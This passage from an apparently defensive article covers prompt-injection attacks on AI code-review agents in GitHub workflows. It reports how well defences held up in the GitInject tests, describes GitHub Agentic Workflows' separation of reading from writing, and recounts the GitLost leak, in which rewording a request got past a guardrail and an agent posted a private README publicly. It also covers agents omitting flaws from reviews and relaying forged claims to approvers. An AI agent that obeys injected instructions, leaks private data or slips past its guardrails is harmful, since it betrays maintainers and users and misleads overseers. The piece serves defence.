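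Any list of files to remove will also go out of date, because the vendor decides which files its harness loads and can add more with each new version. A filter for Markdown files would catch CLAUDE.md but miss the Python and TypeScript files that define custom tools for the Claude Code Action, although the researchers didn't test these as a route for attacks. The harness's developers know the complete list, which is a good reason for the harness to do the filtering.

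### What each defence cost in GitInject

Isbarov and colleagues ran nine of their attacks against several defences. They left out the two attacks that arrive through issues, because the defences apply only to pull requests. They also gave the agents five harmless review tasks, such as finding a gap in the tests or noticing that the documentation no longer matched the code. They ran every attack and task five times with each defence.

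| Defence | Attacks that still worked (of 9) | Harmless tasks completed (of 5) | What got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 | Everything |
| Not saving the checkout credential | 6 | 5 | Four altered reviews, theft of the Gemini key, denial of wallet |
| Restricting tools | 5 | 4 | Four altered reviews, denial of wallet |
| Removing Markdown files | 3 | 4 | Token theft and an altered review through pull request text, denial of wallet |
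| All three of these | 2 | 4 | An altered review through pull request text, denial of wallet |
| Running only for trusted authors | 0 | 4 | None of the nine |
| All three, plus the author filter | 0 | 3 | None of the nine |
| Advisory-only permissions | 9 | 4 | Everything |

The obvious first step is to stop the workflow from saving the credential, which takes a one-line change. This stopped three thefts without making any of the harmless tasks fail. The researchers recommend it for every repository that uses GitHub's download step, with or without an AI agent. It didn't protect the Gemini key because the harness holds that key in its own process.

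The recommendation for projects that want automatic review of outside contributions is to use all three measures together. Restricting tools and removing Markdown files each reduced the number of completed tasks by one. The combination also reduced it by only one, so both probably interfere with the same task.

The two remaining attacks need other defenses. In the baseline tests, the attack that alters a review through pull request text worked on GPT-4o mini and two older Gemini models but failed on all three Claude models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, so choosing a stronger model should help. Defending against denial of wallet requires a limit on spending or on the length of the text the agent receives, because the project pays for the input even when the model refuses. In the researchers' test, that input cost $0.32 per pull request.

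These counts come from a small set of attacks that the researchers designed in advance. An attacker who knew that the shell was unavailable might find another tool that could read the same key. The researchers say their tool restriction blocks the command they tested, but not necessarily every other way to get the key.

### Why the author filter works and advisory-only permissions don't

The author filter stopped every attack because all nine came from people outside the project. GitHub records each author's relationship to a repository, and the workflow starts the agent only if that relationship is on a trusted list. The filter keeps the agent from reading outsiders' pull requests, but it doesn't make the agent better at resisting a malicious one.

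This has very little downside for a company whose employees write nearly all its code, but it can remove the main benefit of an AI reviewer for a public project. The table understates that loss because it counts the kinds of task the agent completed, not the number of contributors the project turned away.

In these tests, the filter alone stopped as many attacks as all four measures together, and the agent completed one more task with the filter alone. The other measures are still worth keeping, because an attacker who had stolen a trusted contributor's account would pass the filter, as would a malicious instruction file merged earlier. The filter also depends on a reliable identity check, and the Claude Code Action's check once accepted any GitHub App.

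Advisory-only permissions let the agent comment on a pull request but not merge it. All nine attacks still achieved their original goals, because none of them needed the agent to merge anything. The agent could still leak a token in its comment, run up a bill or write a misleading review.

The misleading review is the hardest of these to deal with. If the calendar library's hijacked AI reviewer reports no security problems, a busy maintainer may merge the change on that basis. Advisory-only permissions stop the agent from merging malicious code by itself, but to catch a flaw the agent has left out of its review, a person has to read the code without relying on the agent's verdict.

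### Separating reading from writing

Another approach is to let the agent read the project and propose changes, while a separate program with write access decides which changes to make. GitHub Agentic Workflows is the best-known product built this way. Maintainers describe a task in plain English in a Markdown file, and the tool converts it into an ordinary GitHub Actions workflow. GitHub made the tool generally available on its Free, Team and Enterprise plans on 28 October 2026, according to *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026).

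GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) assumes that the agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, communicate through unintended channels and misuse legitimate ones. GitHub therefore gives the agent no secrets, checks each proposed write and logs the whole process.

A typical run has five stages:

1. An event starts the workflow. The tool checks the role and permissions of whoever caused the event, and cleans up the text it will pass to the agent.
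2. The agent, which can be Copilot, Codex or Claude Code, runs in a sandbox with read-only access to GitHub and a network allowlist. A separate proxy keeps the agent's authentication token out of its reach.
3. If the agent wants to post a comment or change a file, it writes a structured request. The tool saves the request without carrying it out.
4. Another job examines the agent's output. GitHub's *Threat Detection* says that this job looks for injection attempts, leaked secrets and malicious code.
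5. A final job carries out the requests the workflow allows, using only the permissions needed for them.

The maintainers list the allowed kinds of request in advance. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft from October, defines the gateway that receives these requests and keeps the agent's permissions separate from those of the final job. If the calendar library's workflow allows only comments, a hijacked agent can ask to push code or edit another person's issue, but the final job has no instructions for carrying out either request.

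This design would have blocked several of the attacks described earlier. In RyotaK's attack on the triage workflow, for example, Claude's commands could read credentials that led to write access. With this design, those credentials would be in a separate job, which starts after the agent has finished and doesn't run the agent's commands.

The fixed structure of the requests matters because the final job has to treat every request as untrusted text. Otherwise, the job would have the "prompt-to-script" flaw that Wang and colleagues found.

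The protection also depends on how people configure it. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) warns that the protection doesn't cover write permissions that maintainers give directly or custom jobs they add. GitHub likewise says that custom steps and integrations need a separate review. It lets each project decide whether a suspicious result blocks the write or goes to a person.

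By default, outside contributions face something like an author filter. According to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*, workflows with the `pull_request` trigger don't run on pull requests from forks unless the maintainers allow it. A public project that wants its agent to review strangers' code has to relax this rule and rely on the later stages.

### GitLost

Noma's GitLost demonstration showed that even a read-only agent could leak private files. In *GitLost*, Levi describes a workflow that started when an issue was assigned. The agent read the issue's title and body, could reply with a comment, and had read access to the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

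Levi wrote an issue that looked like a sales executive's request after a customer meeting. An automation assigned the issue, which started the agent. The agent fetched the README from one public and one private repository, and both files appeared in a public comment. The repositories belonged to Noma's test account.

GitHub's guardrails against this blocked some versions of the request. Levi kept rewording it until adding one ordinary connecting word led the model to answer instead of refusing. A reader's comment in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) suggests the word made the request look like part of the current task. That is plausible, but Levi's result doesn't establish the cause.

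Separating reading from writing could not prevent this attack, because the workflow's owner had given the agent permission to read the private file and the task of posting comments. A scan for keys or malicious code may also miss an ordinary README, since nothing in the text marks it as private. To stop the leak reliably, the checking job would have to identify where the text came from and withhold anything from a private repository.

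A narrower token would have been simpler. A GITHUB_TOKEN covers only one repository, so somebody must have given this workflow a broader credential. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* describes the case as an over-permissioned workflow combined with a guardrail that an attacker could bypass with the right wording. That is fair, but organisations have good reasons to want cross-repository access. An agent answering a bug report about a public library may need to look at the private service that the library connects to.

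GitHub doesn't appear to have given a public explanation. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that the company didn't respond to questions from the news site The Register. It also says GitHub had not added a documentation note, proposed by Noma, warning teams about sharing keys between repositories. Callahan (2026), in *GitLost*, however, says GitHub updated its documentation to describe the vulnerable configuration but issued no CVE or security advisory. Callahan's article is the weaker source, but the two accounts could both be right if GitHub changed the documentation after The Next Web published.

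Until a checking job can track where text came from, an organisation should assume an agent might publish anything it can read. Vijendra Malhotra, a technology executive quoted by InfoQ, advises treating the contents of any private repository an agent can access as "one well-crafted issue away from public".

### The Rule of Two

Noma's workflow broke Meta's Agents Rule of Two because its agent read untrusted input, had access to private data and could communicate externally. The organisation could have removed any one of these conditions.

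| Condition removed | Change to the workflow | What the organisation gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Start the agent only on issues that employees write | Automatic answers for outsiders |
| Private data | Give the agent a token for the public repository only | Answers that draw on private code |
| External communication | Save the answer as a private draft for an employee to post | Immediate public replies |

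The same combination had exposed agents to attack before GitHub released Agentic Workflows. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* describes an attack on agents that used GitHub's official MCP server. The server let an agent read issues in every repository its user could access, and also open pull requests. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner showed that a malicious issue in a public repository could make such an agent reveal private information about its user.

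GitHub's design moves the ability to write into another job, but this satisfies the Rule of Two only if that job can reject a harmful request, even when the model that wrote the request has been misled. If the job posts whatever comment the agent requests, the agent can still communicate with the outside world and so meets the rule's third condition, even though it cannot write directly.

The rule also misses some attacks. Suppose an AI reviewer reads a stranger's pull request and posts a review, but has no access to secrets or private code. It meets only two conditions, yet text in the pull request can still cause it to leave a security flaw out of its review. The rule limits the direct damage from a hijack but doesn't make the agent's judgment trustworthy.

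Applying the rule to one session at a time can leave another gap. For example, the Codex flaw that Novee found let a stranger's instructions pass through AGENTS.md to a later agent with broader permissions. That agent might seem to be reading only trusted files. A project that lets agents share a folder should therefore treat anything an earlier agent wrote as untrusted.

Some useful agents need all three abilities. For those, Meta recommends supervision, such as having a person approve the agent's actions.

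### The case for human approval

Human approval can stop attacks that no other barrier catches. GitHub can require a maintainer to approve each workflow run from an outside contributor before any job starts. Isbarov and colleagues note that refusing approval prevents every attack in their study, including altered reviews and denial of wallet, because the agent never runs.

In GitLost, an automation assigned Levi's issue to the agent without checking whether the request made sense. An employee might have asked why a sales executive was using a public issue to request a file from a private repository.

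Approval is most useful for actions that are rare and hard to undo, such as merging code, using a publishing credential or changing a workflow. The calendar library's maintainers may publish one release a month, so they can take an hour to compare each release with the previous one.

### The case against relying on it

Approving every action takes too much time. If an agent ran 200 commands for a single request and a developer spent 20 seconds checking each one, the checks would take more than an hour. Most developers use an agent to avoid that kind of work.

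People also miss dangerous commands when they do look. The paid testers in Anthropic's study of automatic mode missed most of the planted ones. This is evidence that command-by-command approval works badly, but Anthropic had an interest in the result, and the testers may have been less careful than developers protecting their own projects. The study's detection rate also doesn't show how much of the failure came from fatigue. NIST's warning about approval fatigue is reasonable, but it doesn't measure how quickly fatigue sets in.

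The evidence that an attacker can mislead the approver is more direct. In adnanthekhan's demonstration against Copilot, the attacker added the malicious instructions after the maintainer had read the issue. In tests by Choi and colleagues, Claude Code repeated the attacker's forged claim in its request for approval. A more attentive person would have seen the same false information.

Approval also doesn't protect the run that follows. If a maintainer approves a pull request after skimming its description, the agent is as exposed as it would be without approval.

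A better approval request would show the reviewer records that the attacker can't fake. For a merge, these include the actual code changes, the account GitHub recorded for each comment and the exact commit to be merged. The approval should apply only to that commit and expire if anyone changes the pull request. An agent's summary can help the reviewer navigate these records but shouldn't replace them.

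Human approval still doesn't guarantee a good decision. A careful reviewer can miss a well-disguised flaw, whether or not an agent was involved. Approval works best as a backup to the other barriers, so that reviewers have to check only the few actions that the agent's permissions can't rule out.

### What to do after a compromise

If an agent may have followed an attacker's instructions, its owners should assume that the attacker has everything the agent could access. The 2026 incidents suggest that the order of the response steps matters, because some of the malware reacted when victims tried to remove it.

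To stop a hijacked agent on GitHub, maintainers should turn off its workflow, cancel any runs in progress and, if the attacker may have the token for the agent's App, suspend the App. They should cancel runs even if the agent seems to have finished, because a program it started could keep the job open and the GITHUB_TOKEN valid. They should also save the logs elsewhere, because an attacker who has a token with the right permissions can delete them.

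The safest response to a hijacked agent on a developer's machine is to shut down the machine and then revoke its tokens from a clean one. Malware may keep running after somebody closes the agent, and it may erase files when a stolen token is revoked, as one version of Mini Shai-Hulud does. Restarting the infected machine normally could restart the malware, so anyone who needs files from that machine should copy them from the disk without booting the installed operating system.

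The owners should revoke every credential the agent could reach, including any with no logged sign of theft. These include credentials in environment variables, tokens saved on disk, the model provider's key, package-publishing tokens and any cloud role the workflow could assume. The owners also need to check whether each credential gives access to others, since one with few permissions can lead to one with more.

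In cloud accounts, the owners should also look for new keys, changed roles and new sign-in permissions. They should cancel active sessions too, because temporary credentials may keep working until they expire, even after the workflow loses access to the role.

Before they build another release, the maintainers should delete every cache that the compromised workflow could write to. They have to stop the workflow first, or it could fill them again. A self-hosted runner needs rebuilding because the attacker's files may still be on it.

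**Look for changes that will bring the attacker back.** Checking the latest files on the default branch will miss many of them.

| Where to look | What an attacker may have left |
|---|---|
| Every branch | Malicious commits on branches that nobody is using, sometimes with false dates |
| Agent and editor settings | Hooks or tasks that run when someone opens the project |
| Instruction files and skills | Text that misleads the next agent |
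| Workflow files | Steps that send secrets elsewhere, including ones left from an earlier attack |
| Published packages | Code that appears in the release but not in the source |

GitHub's record of pushes is a better guide than commit dates to what changed while the agent was hijacked. Maintainers should compare each package released in that period with a fresh build from trusted source code. A valid provenance attestation doesn't prove that a release is safe, since TanStack's malicious packages also had valid attestations.

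If a package is malicious, the maintainers should publish a clean version, withdraw or flag the bad one, and tell users which machines may be affected. Someone who installed a credential stealer needs to replace their credentials as well as the package.

The owners should confirm that the old credentials fail by using each one, from a clean machine, to make a harmless request, such as asking the service which account it belongs to. If the service returns an account name, the attacker can still use that credential. A settings page that shows no active tokens isn't sufficient proof, as Cline learned when it deleted the wrong token.
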